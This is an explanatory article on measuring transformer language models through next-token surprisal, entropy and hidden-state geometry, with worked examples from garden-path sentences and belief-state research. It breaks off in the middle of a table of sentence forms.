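# Hidden-State Geometry and Next-Token Surprisal as Tools for Analysing Transformer Language Models

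## What do surprisal and hidden-state geometry measure?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words "Thanks for all the", it computes a probability for each item in its vocabulary, such as "fish", coming next. The standard design for large language models is the transformer, a neural network that turns each piece of a text into a list of numbers (a vector) and then revises those vectors over many layers. A decoder is a transformer that predicts each piece of a text from the pieces before it. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a decoder, and so are most of the models behind today's chatbots.

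Surprisal and hidden-state geometry are two ways to study what a decoder does with a sentence. Surprisal measures the model's output by converting the probability it gave each word into a score, which is higher for less probable words. Hidden-state geometry measures the distances and angles between the internal vectors that the model computes on the way to its prediction.

Linguists have computed surprisal since 2001, before transformers existed, and it is still the usual choice. *Garden Path Traversal in GPT-2* (Jurayj, Rudman and Eickhoff, 2022) argues against using it as the default. The paper applies both methods to the same sentences and concludes that distances between hidden states give steadier results and show moments of ambiguity that surprisal misses. To judge this claim, we need to know what number each method produces and what it is computed from.

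### One sentence through a decoder

"The horse raced past the barn fell" has been a standard example in linguistics since 1970. It is grammatical (the horse that someone raced past the barn fell down), but most people have to reread it.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. The vocabulary of possible tokens does not change after training. The largest GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 48 layers, and vectors of 1,600 numbers, according to *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. Hugging Face's 2026 explainer *J-Space* reports that vectors in current models usually contain several thousand numbers.

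Next the model looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one vector per vocabulary entry. In GPT-2 it then adds a vector that encodes the token's position in the text. At this point the vector for "raced" contains no information from the other words in the sentence, such as "horse" and "barn".

The layers supply that context. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes each position as having a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer makes two additions. First, attention brings in information from other positions by taking a weighted sum over the current token and the earlier ones, with larger weights where a similarity score is higher. A feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The hidden state at a position is the vector there after a given layer. If each of the seven words in the horse sentence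 is one token, the largest GPT-2 computes 7 × 48 = 336 hidden states, which together contain more than half a million numbers.

A decoder's attention mask sets the weight of every later position to zero, so the hidden state at "barn" is the same whether the next word is "fell" or the sentence ends there. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the hidden state represents the current token in the lowest layers and usually represents the following token in the highest, because the model is trained to predict the next token.

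After the last layer, the model normalises the vector (rescales its numbers to a standard range) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is high when the final hidden state points in much the same direction as the token's column in the matrix. Many models reuse the transposed embedding table as the unembedding matrix.

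Logits can be any real number. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities for the whole vocabulary form the next-token distribution. The model computes this distribution at one position to predict the token at the next, so the final hidden state at "barn" gives the distribution for the token after "barn".

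### Surprisal and entropy

The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in context:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | context)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Each halving of a word's probability adds one bit, so a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and a word with probability 1/64 has 6 bits. A word with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal has no upper limit.

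*Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2019) gives the same formula with the hidden state in place of the context, −log₂ p(xᵢ | hᵢ₋₁), where hᵢ₋₁ is the network's state before it takes in word xᵢ. The networks in the paper were of an older, recurrent type, but the same indexing applies to decoders, where the probability of "fell" comes from the hidden state at "barn". Training reduces surprisal, since each word's surprisal is its contribution to the training loss.

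When a word splits into several tokens, researchers must choose how to measure its surprisal. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) adds up the surprisals of all the tokens, which gives the surprisal of the whole word because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. *When Context Misleads* (2026) uses only the first token's surprisal. If a word has two tokens with probabilities 1/4 and 1/8, the first method gives 5 bits and the second gives 2. Neither convention is wrong, but their results can't be compared directly.

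Entropy uses the same distribution differently. It is the average surprisal over all possible next tokens, weighting each by its probability, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) defines it:

entropy = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The three-token example above has an entropy of 1.20 bits, which we can calculate before seeing the next token. The surprisal depends on which token comes next, and will be 0.59, 2.03 or 3.47 bits.

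Surprisal and entropy can differ widely. If 64 words are equally probable, entropy is 6 bits, and whichever word occurs also has a surprisal of 6 bits. If one word has probability 63/64 and another has 1/64, entropy is only about 0.12 bits because the outcome is nearly certain, but the rare word still has a surprisal of 6 bits if it occurs. We therefore can't tell from a surprisal of 6 bits alone whether the model had one strong prediction that failed or no strong prediction at all.

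Words split into several tokens complicate entropy too, because so many possible token sequences can form a word. *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* (2025) estimates whole-word entropy by random sampling and compares it with first-token entropy, which takes less computation. Other researchers have computed entropy over the next several words or the whole remainder of the sentence, so readers need to check which kind of entropy a paper reports.

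Surprisal came into linguistics as a theory of human reading. In *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, Hale (2001) proposed that the effort of reading a word depends on how much probability the word removes from the analyses of the sentence that were still possible. Hale applied this idea to "The horse raced past the barn fell", using a small hand-built grammar whose rule probabilities came mainly from a sample of parsed text. In that grammar, "horse" has a probability of 1/2, so its surprisal is 1 bit. "Fell" has a probability of about 1 in 60, or a surprisal of 5.9 bits, because it rules out the analysis in which "raced" is the main verb.

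*Expectation-based syntactic comprehension* (Levy, 2007) gave surprisal a stronger theoretical justification. In Levy's theory, a reader holds a probability distribution over all the complete analyses the sentence might have, and each new word eliminates some of them. If the eliminated analyses held three quarters of the probability, the probability of each remaining analysis must be multiplied by four to bring the total back to one. By a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the size of this revision is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The word's probability was 1/4, so its surprisal is also 2 bits. Levy proved that the two quantities are always equal, whatever form the analyses take. A linguist who accepts the theory can therefore calculate the size of the revision from the word's probability alone, which any language model can supply.

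Surprisal's practical advantages are just as large. One run of the model gives one number per word, with nothing further to train and no layer to choose. The number is in bits, and a bit means the same thing in GPT-2 as in a model a thousand times its size.

### Distances between hidden states

The 1,600 numbers in a GPT-2 hidden state have no labels, and an observer can learn very little from one hidden state without comparing it with another. Researchers usually compare the hidden states of the same word in two slightly different sentences. Jurayj and colleagues, for instance, compared "When the dog scratched the vet took off the muzzle" with a version that has a comma after "scratched". They matched each token except the comma with its counterpart ("vet" with "vet", "took" with "took") and measured the distance between the two hidden states at each word.

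Three measures are common for comparing two hidden states. Let the hidden state be **a** = (1, 2, 2) in one sentence and **b** = (3, 2, 6) in the other.

- Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences, coordinate by coordinate: 2 + 0 + 4 = 6.
- Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance. It squares the differences, adds them and takes the square root: √(4 + 0 + 16) ≈ 4.47.
- Cosine similarity compares directions. It multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate, adds the products (3 + 4 + 12 = 19) and divides by the product of the two lengths, which are 3 and 7 here: 19/21 ≈ 0.90.

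A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so doubling **b** to (6, 4, 12) leaves it at 0.90, while the Manhattan distance rises from 6 to 17 and the Euclidean distance from 4.47 to 11.36. The measures also differ in how far one extreme coordinate can dominate the result. This matters a good deal in GPT-2 and is why Jurayj and colleagues preferred Manhattan distance.

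The same calculation can be applied within a single sentence. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* takes one minus the cosine between the hidden states of consecutive words. This measures how much the representation changes from one word to the next, rather than how much it differs between two sentences.

### Probes and the logit lens

A distance shows that two hidden states differ, but not in what respect. Researchers use probes to investigate this. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a linguistic property from a model's hidden states while the model stays frozen (Iyyer, 2024, *Probing / interpretability*). For example, researchers might collect the hidden states at several thousand nouns, label each noun as a subject or an object, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that a simple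 classifier can extract the information from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it.

The logit lens applies the unembedding to the hidden state at an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last, to get a provisional next-token distribution. It requires no labels or training. *interpreting GPT* introduced the method and found that GPT-2's predictions change fairly regularly across layers, often from nonsense in the earliest layers to shallow guesses and then to good ones. After the text "GPT-3, an aut", the top candidate in some middle layers was "oreceptor" (as in "autoreceptor"), and only later did it change to the correct "oregressive". One can also compute surprisal from these provisional distributions, so the lens connects the two families of measurement.

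It works only to the extent that intermediate layers use the same coordinates as the final one, and its output for early layers is often unreadable. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is meant to correct for this. It estimates how a change at a given layer affects the final layer, averages that effect over a thousand texts, and uses the average to translate the hidden state into the final layer's coordinates before applying the unembedding.

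### The test sentences

Natural text varies in too many ways at once to show clearly what causes a difference in surprisal or distance. Much of the evidence therefore comes from minimal pairs, sentences that differ in one controlled respect. A standard example is the pair "The key to the cabinets was" and "The key to the cabinets were". The verb has to agree with "key", and a model that has learned this should assign lower surprisal to "was", even though the plural "cabinets" is closer to the verb.

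The two sentences in this pair have identical text before the verb, so their hidden states up to that point are also identical. Both probabilities come from the same distribution, and the geometry can differ only from the verb onward.

Garden-path sentences reverse the arrangement, with the same critical word after two different openings. The opening of a garden-path sentence invites a reading that a later word, called the disambiguating word, rules out. Most of the literature covers three types. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026) illustrates all three with sentences about a lamb in which the disambiguating word is always "remained".

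| Type | Garden-path sentence | Unambiguous control |
|---|---|---|
| NP/Z | When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm. | When the girl attacked, the lamb remained relatively calm. |
| NP/S | The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm. | The girl found that the lamb remained relatively calm. |
| MV/RR | The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm. | The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm. |

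In the NP/Z ("noun phrase or zero complement") sentence, "the lamb" looks like the object of "attacked", but the verb has no object. In the NP/S ("noun phrase or sentential complement") sentence, "the lamb" looks like the object of "found", but the girl found out a fact about the lamb. In the MV/RR ("main verb or reduced relative") sentence, "fed" looks like the main verb, with the girl doing the feeding, but it belongs to a shortened relative clause in which someone fed the lamb to her. The sentence about the horse raced past the barn is also of this type.

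The garden-path effect in surprisal is the surprisal of the disambiguating word in the ambiguous sentence minus its surprisal in an unambiguous control. Hale had already made such a comparison with "The banker told about the buy-back resigned". Under a second small grammar, "resigned" had a surprisal of 6.68 bits in this sentence and 5.88 bits when "who was" came before "told", an effect of 0.80 bits.

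The simple control is not enough for hidden states, because adding a comma or a "that" changes the text, and some of the distance between the two versions will reflect the added token rather than any ambiguity. Jurayj and colleagues therefore also used a version of each sentence with a verb that prevents the ambiguity, such as "struggled" instead of "scratched" or "ridden" instead of "raced". Nobody takes "the vet" to be the object of "struggled", so adding a comma after that verb removes little ambiguity. If the comma shifts the hidden states much more after "scratched" than after "struggled", the ambiguity is a more likely cause than the added token.

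### Scoring a word and describing a state

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is given the words before it. A hidden state describes the model's condition at one position in the text and does not depend on the words that follow. For example, once the model has processed "The girl found the lamb", the hidden state at "lamb" is fixed in every layer. It is the same whether the next word is "remained", which will probably have a high surprisal, or "and", which will probably have a low one. Adding "that" after "found" changes the state at "lamb", even if the next word is still "remained".

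Like surprisal, entropy is computed from the next-token distribution, but it is available at "lamb", before the next token is known, as the hidden state is.

The difference in timing affects how to align the measurements. Jurayj and colleagues compared hidden states at the word before the disambiguating one, whereas earlier studies compared surprisal at the disambiguating word itself. A large distance at "lamb" and a large surprisal difference at "remained" may reflect the same event, since the model computes the probability of "remained" from the final hidden state at "lamb". In the largest GPT-2, the 1,600 numbers in that hidden state are converted into 50,257 probabilities, and surprisal uses only the probability of the word that came next.

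## What does the probability of one word leave out?

Surprisal summarises a decoder's processing of each word in a single number. Barenholtz (2026) objects in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* that this number leaves out too much. Two words with the same probability have the same surprisal, even if one keeps the hidden states moving in the same direction and the other turns them sharply.

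Three steps lead from the hidden states to the surprisal, and each can lose something:

- The model computes a hidden state for every token at every layer, but only the final-layer state at the current position goes into the unembedding.
- The unembedding and the softmax turn that state into the next-token distribution.
- Surprisal takes the probability of one token from the distribution.

The last two steps fit into two formulas. Let h be the final hidden state, norm the last normalisation and W the unembedding matrix, written with one row per vocabulary token. Then

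z = W · norm(h)

surprisal of token w = log Σ exp(z) − z_w

where z is the list of logits and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms the result is in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. The logits of all the other tokens matter only through the sum, so they could swap places without changing the result.

### From the distribution to one probability

Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, and a model gives them the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) in one context and (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) in another. If the first token comes next, its surprisal is 1 bit in both contexts. The entropy is also the same, 1.69 bits, because the two lists contain the same numbers in a different order. Yet the second token is three times as probable in the first context as in the second. If the second token continued one reading of an ambiguous sentence and the fourth continued the other, the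 model would give more probability to one reading in the first context and to the other reading in the second.

A measure that uses the whole distribution registers the change. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is Σ p log(p/q). The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two distributions by taking the KL divergence of each from their average and then averaging the two results. Here the average distribution is (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2), and each context diverges from it by

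0.3 log₂(0.3/0.2) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.075 bits

so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.075 bits, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The difference that surprisal misses can be much larger. If a word has probability p in both contexts, the remaining 1 − p can fall on entirely different tokens, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions is then 1 − p bits. That is 0.5 bits for a word with a surprisal of 1 bit, and 0.98 bits for a word with a surprisal of 6 bits. Surprisal is therefore least informative about the model's other predictions when the word is improbable, as disambiguating words usually are.

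Whole-distribution measures have the opposite weakness, because a large relative change in the probability of one unlikely word barely affects them. Suppose that a disambiguating word has probability 1/1000 in one context and 1/4000 in another, and that the probabilities of all other tokens rise proportionally to make up the difference. The word's surprisal rises by 2 bits, a sizeable garden-path effect, but the KL divergence between the distributions is only about 0.0009 bits. A researcher who knows in advance which word matters can learn more from that word's probability than from a comparison of all 50,257 token probabilities.

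This loss is also the easiest to avoid, because a researcher can save the whole distribution, which the model already computes to give one probability. So an effect that appears in a hidden-state measure but not in surprisal may still be visible in the model's output distribution.

### From the final hidden state to the distribution

For the most part, the final hidden state does not contain much more information than the prediction computed from it.

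The softmax removes very little from the logits. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) notes that the log-probabilities in any context are the logits minus a constant, the log of the softmax denominator. Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels this constant and gives the exact difference between the two logits. The full distribution therefore determines all the logits up to a constant shared by all of them.

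In some models, the full set of next-token probabilities is enough to recover the normalised final state. For example, a toy model might have three tokens, a normalised final state of two numbers, and a matrix W with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The state (2, 1) then gives the logits from the earlier softmax example, 2, 1 and 0, whose probabilities were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the third is 2, and the logarithm of the ratio of the second to the third is 1, which are the two numbers in the state.

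Each logit difference gives one linear equation about the normalised state, so D independent equations determine a state of D numbers. This requires the differences between the rows of W to span all D dimensions. They don't if moving the state in some direction leaves every logit unchanged, or raises them all equally so that the softmax cancels the change. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves the central step, that the log-ratios of the output probabilities are a linear transformation of the vector that enters the unembedding. In the largest GPT-2, the probabilities of 1,601 suitably chosen tokens would be enough to calculate all 1,600 numbers in the state.

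The large vocabulary makes this possible. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) points out that the unembedding confines the logits to a space with as many dimensions as the hidden state, however large the vocabulary is. This limit, called the softmax bottleneck, restricts the distributions a model can produce, but it doesn't erase differences between hidden states.

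GPT-2's normalisation subtracts the mean of the 1,600 numbers in the final hidden state and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling that state leaves the prediction almost unchanged. A researcher who measures Euclidean distance before this step will count differences in length that have practically no effect on the output.

After normalisation, every movement of the state changes the output if the rank condition holds, but some change it far more than others. For a small movement Δ of the normalised state, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is

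KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀWᵀ(diag p − ppᵀ)WΔ

Here p is the list of probabilities, and diag p is the matrix with p on its diagonal. WΔ is the change in each logit. The rest of the expression computes the variance of these changes, weighting each token by its probability. The divergence is about half that variance, in nats.

In the toy model, raising the first number in the state by 0.1 changes the logits by (0.1, 0, 0), and the divergence is about 0.0011 nats. Raising both numbers by 0.1 changes the logits by (0.1, 0.1, 0). This change is 1.4 times as long, but the divergence is only 0.0004 nats, because the logits of the two most probable tokens rise equally and only the least probable token loses probability.

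Three kinds of movement therefore leave the output nearly unchanged:

- movements that change all the logits by similar amounts;
- movements that mainly affect tokens with very low probabilities;
- movements almost perpendicular to every row of W, which hardly change any logit.

Euclidean and Manhattan distance don't depend on W or the probabilities, so two final states can be far apart on either measure and still give almost the same predictions. A difference in the final layer can affect the model only through those predictions, because attention at later positions uses only the outputs of earlier layers. The same kind of difference in a middle layer might still influence a later word.

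### Hidden states almost always identify the text

The argument about rank concerns the last step of the computation. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole path from the text to the final hidden state. It proves that in a decoder this mapping is almost surely injective, meaning that different texts produce different final hidden states.

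The proof treats the distance between two texts' final states as a function of the model's parameters. The usual components of a transformer are real-analytic, which means that a power series describes them around every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with zero volume. For any two given texts, Nikolaou and colleagues construct parameters that give them different final states, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Random initialisation therefore has probability zero of choosing parameters that make the distance zero. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that a finite number of gradient-descent steps can't move the parameters into that set.

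The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a limited text length, smooth activation functions and starting parameters drawn from a continuous distribution. Exceptions are easy to build by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings, so that swapping them leaves every hidden state the same. The theorem also does not cover models whose parameters have been rounded.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for exceptions in trained models. They compared the final-position states of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model or layer. But some pairs were very close. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest Euclidean distance between two states was 0.001, compared with 0.620 in the last layer.

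They also recovered texts from hidden states. Their algorithm uses a copy of the model and the states at every position in one layer. At each position, it tries tokens until the model produces the matching state. On 100 texts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per text. Trying the tokens in random order, without gradients to guide the search, took over an hour. An older method for finding prompts recovered none of the texts. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that injectivity guarantees one correct answer, and the difficulty is in computing it.

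If the hidden state identifies the text, it contains every fact that anyone could work out from the text, including its grammatical structure and the number of vowels. "The information is present in the hidden state" is therefore a weak claim, because it would be true even if the model had never used or organised that information.

The method of proof extends to surprisal. The probability of a particular next word is also a real-analytic function of the parameters, and for any two contexts, some choice of parameters makes it differ. In exact arithmetic, the surprisal of one fixed word would therefore almost surely differ slightly after every possible text. The three steps need not make different inputs identical, but they make differences too small to notice or too complicated for a simple method to extract. To be useful, a claim about hidden states must include how large a difference is,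 or how simple a probe can find it and against what control.

### From all the layers to the final hidden state

The final state at one position is used only to predict the next token. Information that doesn't help with that prediction but will matter for a later one can stay in the earlier layers, where attention from later positions can still reach it.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied this with artificial training text generated by hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random among a few states and emits a token at each move, but an observer sees only the tokens. Their simplest example, the zero-one-random process, repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit.

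An observer who knows the rules but not the starting point can keep a probability for each hidden state. This set of probabilities is the belief state. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of each move that emits token x, the belief state after seeing x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of x.

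Suppose the observer starts with equal probabilities and sees "01". The random bit must come next. If the observer sees "10" instead, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, the next token has a probability of 1/2 of being 0. If it is 0, the token after that must be 0 in the first case ("010") and 1 in the second ("100"). The histories "01" and "10" therefore give the same next-token distribution and surprisal, but they can lead to opposite predictions one step later.

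Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, with four layers and 64 numbers per hidden state, on two processes that were more complicated. The training data contained only the tokens. The researchers then calculated the correct belief state for every input and fitted a linear regression from the hidden states to the belief states.

One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, and its belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The regression recovered the fractal from the final layer. It worked about as well when the researchers fitted it to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, and it failed when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs. Still, this result can't show that hidden states contain more than the next-token distribution, because in Mess3 that distribution determines the belief state.

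The other process, random-random-XOR, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the model needs the first bit to predict the third. The process has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token distribution. The regression didn't recover them from any single layer, including the final one, but it did when the researchers joined the hidden states of all the layers into one vector. Distances among the recovered points closely matched those among the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched those among next-token distributions much less well (R² = 0.31).

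The comparison of 0.95 with 0.31 is somewhat lopsided, because the regression's target was the belief states and the long vector gave it several times as many numbers to work with. But belief states with the same next-token distribution cannot be distinguished from that distribution alone, so the model must have kept some of this information elsewhere. Shai and colleagues suggest that training encourages this because it penalises errors at every position, so a distinction that does not help predict the next token can still reduce a later error. They also mention a hand-built transformer that predicts this process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly, so perfect prediction does not require the linear arrangement found in trained models.

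These processes have at most five hidden states and three tokens, so they are much simpler than English. Several later papers have extended the work. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes an algorithm that attention could use to carry out a constrained form of belief updating. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trained a transformer on two processes that influence each other, and recovered the belief states for both from the last layer with an R² of at least 0.992.

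In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved from toy transformers to six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters, which they did not train further. They gave each model 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model and examined the last 5,000 positions, after the predictions had settled. Across 40 processes, linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

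The most relevant control measured how well a linear regression could recover the belief states from the true next-token probabilities. In two of the four families of processes, the regression recovered them better from the hidden states than from those probabilities or their logarithms. Results were mixed in a third family, and the hidden states had no advantage in Mess3, as the theory requires. The size of the advantage also correlated with the theoretical prediction, at 0.85 or more for most comparisons.

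Balcells and colleagues also trained a separate readout for each layer to predict the true next-token probabilities. In most cases, the best readouts were more accurate than the model's own output. They had an unfair advantage because they were trained on the true probabilities, but the result still suggests that some information useful for predicting the next token doesn't fully reach the output.

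When the researchers moved the hidden states towards a different belief state, the model's predictions shifted to match it. This doesn't show whether the model uses the information in the belief state beyond the next-token probabilities. Those probabilities are a linear function of the belief state, so changing the belief state usually changes them too. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the belief state affects later predictions. They had also chosen processes that the models could learn to predict well.

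Evidence from realistic text is weaker. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary prose while a hidden variable slightly altered the model's hidden states at each token. The variable had eight values arranged in a ring. It usually kept its value from one token to the next, and otherwise moved to a neighbouring value. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the prose alone and tried to recover the probabilities that an ideal observer would give to the eight values.

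The best layer gave an R² of 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the variable jumped to any other value instead of a neighbour, reached 0.41. Most of the R² therefore came from recognising how each value affects the text, and only about 0.08 came from learning the order of the ring. Before the variable first changed in a passage, when the order can't help, the two models did equally well. This supports Jerpelea's explanation of the small gap, but an R² of 0.49 is still well below the near-perfect recovery in artificial sequences.

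### Surprisal and changes of interpretation

These experiments seem to conflict with Levy's theorem. If surprisal equals the size of the revision a word causes, two words with the same surprisal should cause equal revisions. Whether the conflict is real depends on what the reader, or the model, is revising.

In Levy's proof, each possible analysis includes the complete string of words as well as any grammatical structure. Surprisal equals the KL divergence of the new distribution over these analyses from the old one, so it measures a revision over both words and structures. Part of that revision is just learning which word came next.

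Most linguists would like to separate that part from the change in interpretation. Hoover (2024), in *The Cost of Information*, does so by letting Z stand for the interpretation without the words. An interpretation then makes some words more likely than others but needn't determine them. By Bayes' rule, p(z | w)/p(z) = p(w | z)/p(w) for any interpretation z. Taking logarithms and averaging over the interpretations that remain after the word gives

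surprisal(w) = KL(p(Z | w) ‖ p(Z)) + E[−log p(w | Z)]

The first term is the belief update, the change in the probabilities of the interpretations. The second term, which Hoover calls reconstruction information, is the average surprisal the word would still have if the reader already knew the interpretation. This term is zero when each interpretation either guarantees the word or excludes it, and surprisal then equals the belief update, as in Levy's equation.

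We can apply this to "The girl found the lamb". Suppose the reading in which the girl finds an animal has probability 3/4, and the reading in which she learns a fact about the lamb has probability 1/4. The next-word probabilities below are invented.

| Next word | Probability if she found an animal | Probability if she found out a fact | Surprisal | Belief update | Reconstruction information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
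| remained | 0 | 1/8 | 5 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| beside | 1/32 | 1/32 | 5 bits | 0 bits | 5 bits |
| was | 0 | 1/2 | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |

"Remained" and "beside" have the same surprisal, but "remained" eliminates the favoured reading, while "beside" leaves both readings as probable as before. "Was" has a lower surprisal than "beside" but changes the probabilities of the readings more.

The zero-one-random process gives a similar example. After "01", the observer already knows the position in the cycle, so a 0 with a surprisal of 1 bit adds no information about it. After "10", two positions are possible, and a 0 with the same surprisal provides the 1 bit of information needed to determine which is correct.

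The belief update can't exceed the surprisal, as Zhou and colleagues point out, because reconstruction information can't be negative. A word with a surprisal of half a bit can't cause a 2-bit change of interpretation in a system that follows Bayes' rule. But a high surprisal doesn't guarantee a large update. In "The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the table", which Zhou and colleagues compare, the last words have similar effects on the grammatical analysis but very different surprisals. They then test whether the syntactic update alone predicts reading times.

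Misspellings are a more extreme case because a particular typing error is very improbable, but a reader who recognises the intended word has little reason to revise their beliefs about the meaning. *When unpredictable does not mean difficult to process* (Vigly, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses misspellings as a test case because surprisal should overestimate how much those beliefs change.

The size of the update also depends on how finely Z divides the interpretations. "Beside" causes no update if Z covers only the two grammatical readings, but a good deal of updating if Z includes where the lamb was standing. Levy's equation doesn't require this choice, because the total is the same however one divides the analyses. Levy therefore calls surprisal a causal bottleneck, meaning that two models that give every word the same probability make the same predictions about reading difficulty, whatever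 representations they use.

To measure the update in a decoder, a researcher has to choose Z and find a way to read its probabilities from the hidden states. Zhou and colleagues instead used a separate parser they built from RoBERTa, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. They therefore measured updates to the parser's analyses, and updates in a decoder could differ. The distance between a decoder's hidden states at "lamb" and at the next word isn't a substitute, because it would be greater than zero even if the next word were "beside".

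## Can hidden states show an ambiguity that surprisal misses?

A hidden state can contain information that the surprisal of one word leaves out. Jurayj and colleagues extended an older test that uses surprisal alone. In three garden-path sentences, they found that GPT-2's hidden states moved apart at a point where surprisal was not unusual, and they concluded that surprisal had missed an ambiguity.

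### Surprisal at the disambiguating word

Futrell and colleagues wanted to know whether language models keep track of the grammatical structure of an unfinished sentence. For the NP/Z type, they wrote 32 sets of sentences on this pattern, each with and without the comma:

- When the dog scratched(,) the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle.
- When the dog struggled(,) the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle.

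They measured how much the surprisal of "took off" rose without the comma, with the "struggled" sentences as the control.

The surprisal of "took off" rose in all four models. The rise was smaller after "struggled" in the two recurrent networks with the most training data (about 90 million and 800 million tokens). The other two models had learned from only 1 million tokens and showed no clear difference between the verbs.

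Futrell and colleagues ran a similar test on 29 sets of MV/RR sentences, such as "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet". Leaving out "who was" before "brought" added between 0.3 and 3.6 bits to the surprisal of "tripped", depending on the model. The omission also raised the surprisal when the verb was "given", which can't be the main verb, although the evidence for this effect was weak in the smallest model. The models seemed not to rely fully on the verb's form to rule out the main-verb reading.

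These results are already evidence about hidden states, because the probability of "tripped" can differ between the two versions only if the hidden state before it also differs.

The size of the difference has a meaning as well. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, write the ideal probability of the next word as an average over all the parses (grammatical analyses) of the words so far:

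p(word) = Σ p(word | parse) × p(parse)

Suppose the disambiguating word is impossible under the wrong reading, the control sentence allows only the right reading, and the two sentences are otherwise alike. If the model gave the right reading a probability of π just before the word, the word is π times as probable in the ambiguous sentence as in the control. The garden-path effect, which is the difference in the word's surprisal between the two sentences, is then −log₂ π bits, or 5 bits if π is 1/32. Under these assumptions, the effect measures how strongly the model favoured the wrong reading just before the disambiguating word.

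Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) turned this design into a pass-or-fail test in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*. One of their examples is "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". To pass, a model must give "found" a lower surprisal when "forgotten" replaces "kicked", and when "who was" comes before "kicked". Adding "who was" must also lower the surprisal of "found" less with "forgotten" than with "kicked".

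Six of Hu and colleagues' 34 groups of tests covered garden paths. The publicly released GPT-2 and its largest version, GPT-2-XL, scored higher on these than every other model in the study. Jurayj and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as showing that GPT-2 does especially poorly and inconsistently on garden paths when judged by surprisal. That could apply at most to copies of GPT-2 that Hu and colleagues trained themselves on 1 million and 5 million tokens, which had the lowest overall scores of any neural network they tested. The claim is therefore not a reason to distrust surprisal in the released model.

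### Hidden-state distances in GPT-2

Jurayj and colleagues collected 83 garden-path sentences from earlier experiments: 43 NP/Z, 20 NP/S and 20 MV/RR. They wrote a script to produce several forms of each.

| Form | NP/Z | NP/S | MV/RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden path | When the dog scratched the vet took off the muzzle. | The coach discovered the player tried to show off all the time. | The horses raced past the barn fell into a ditch. |
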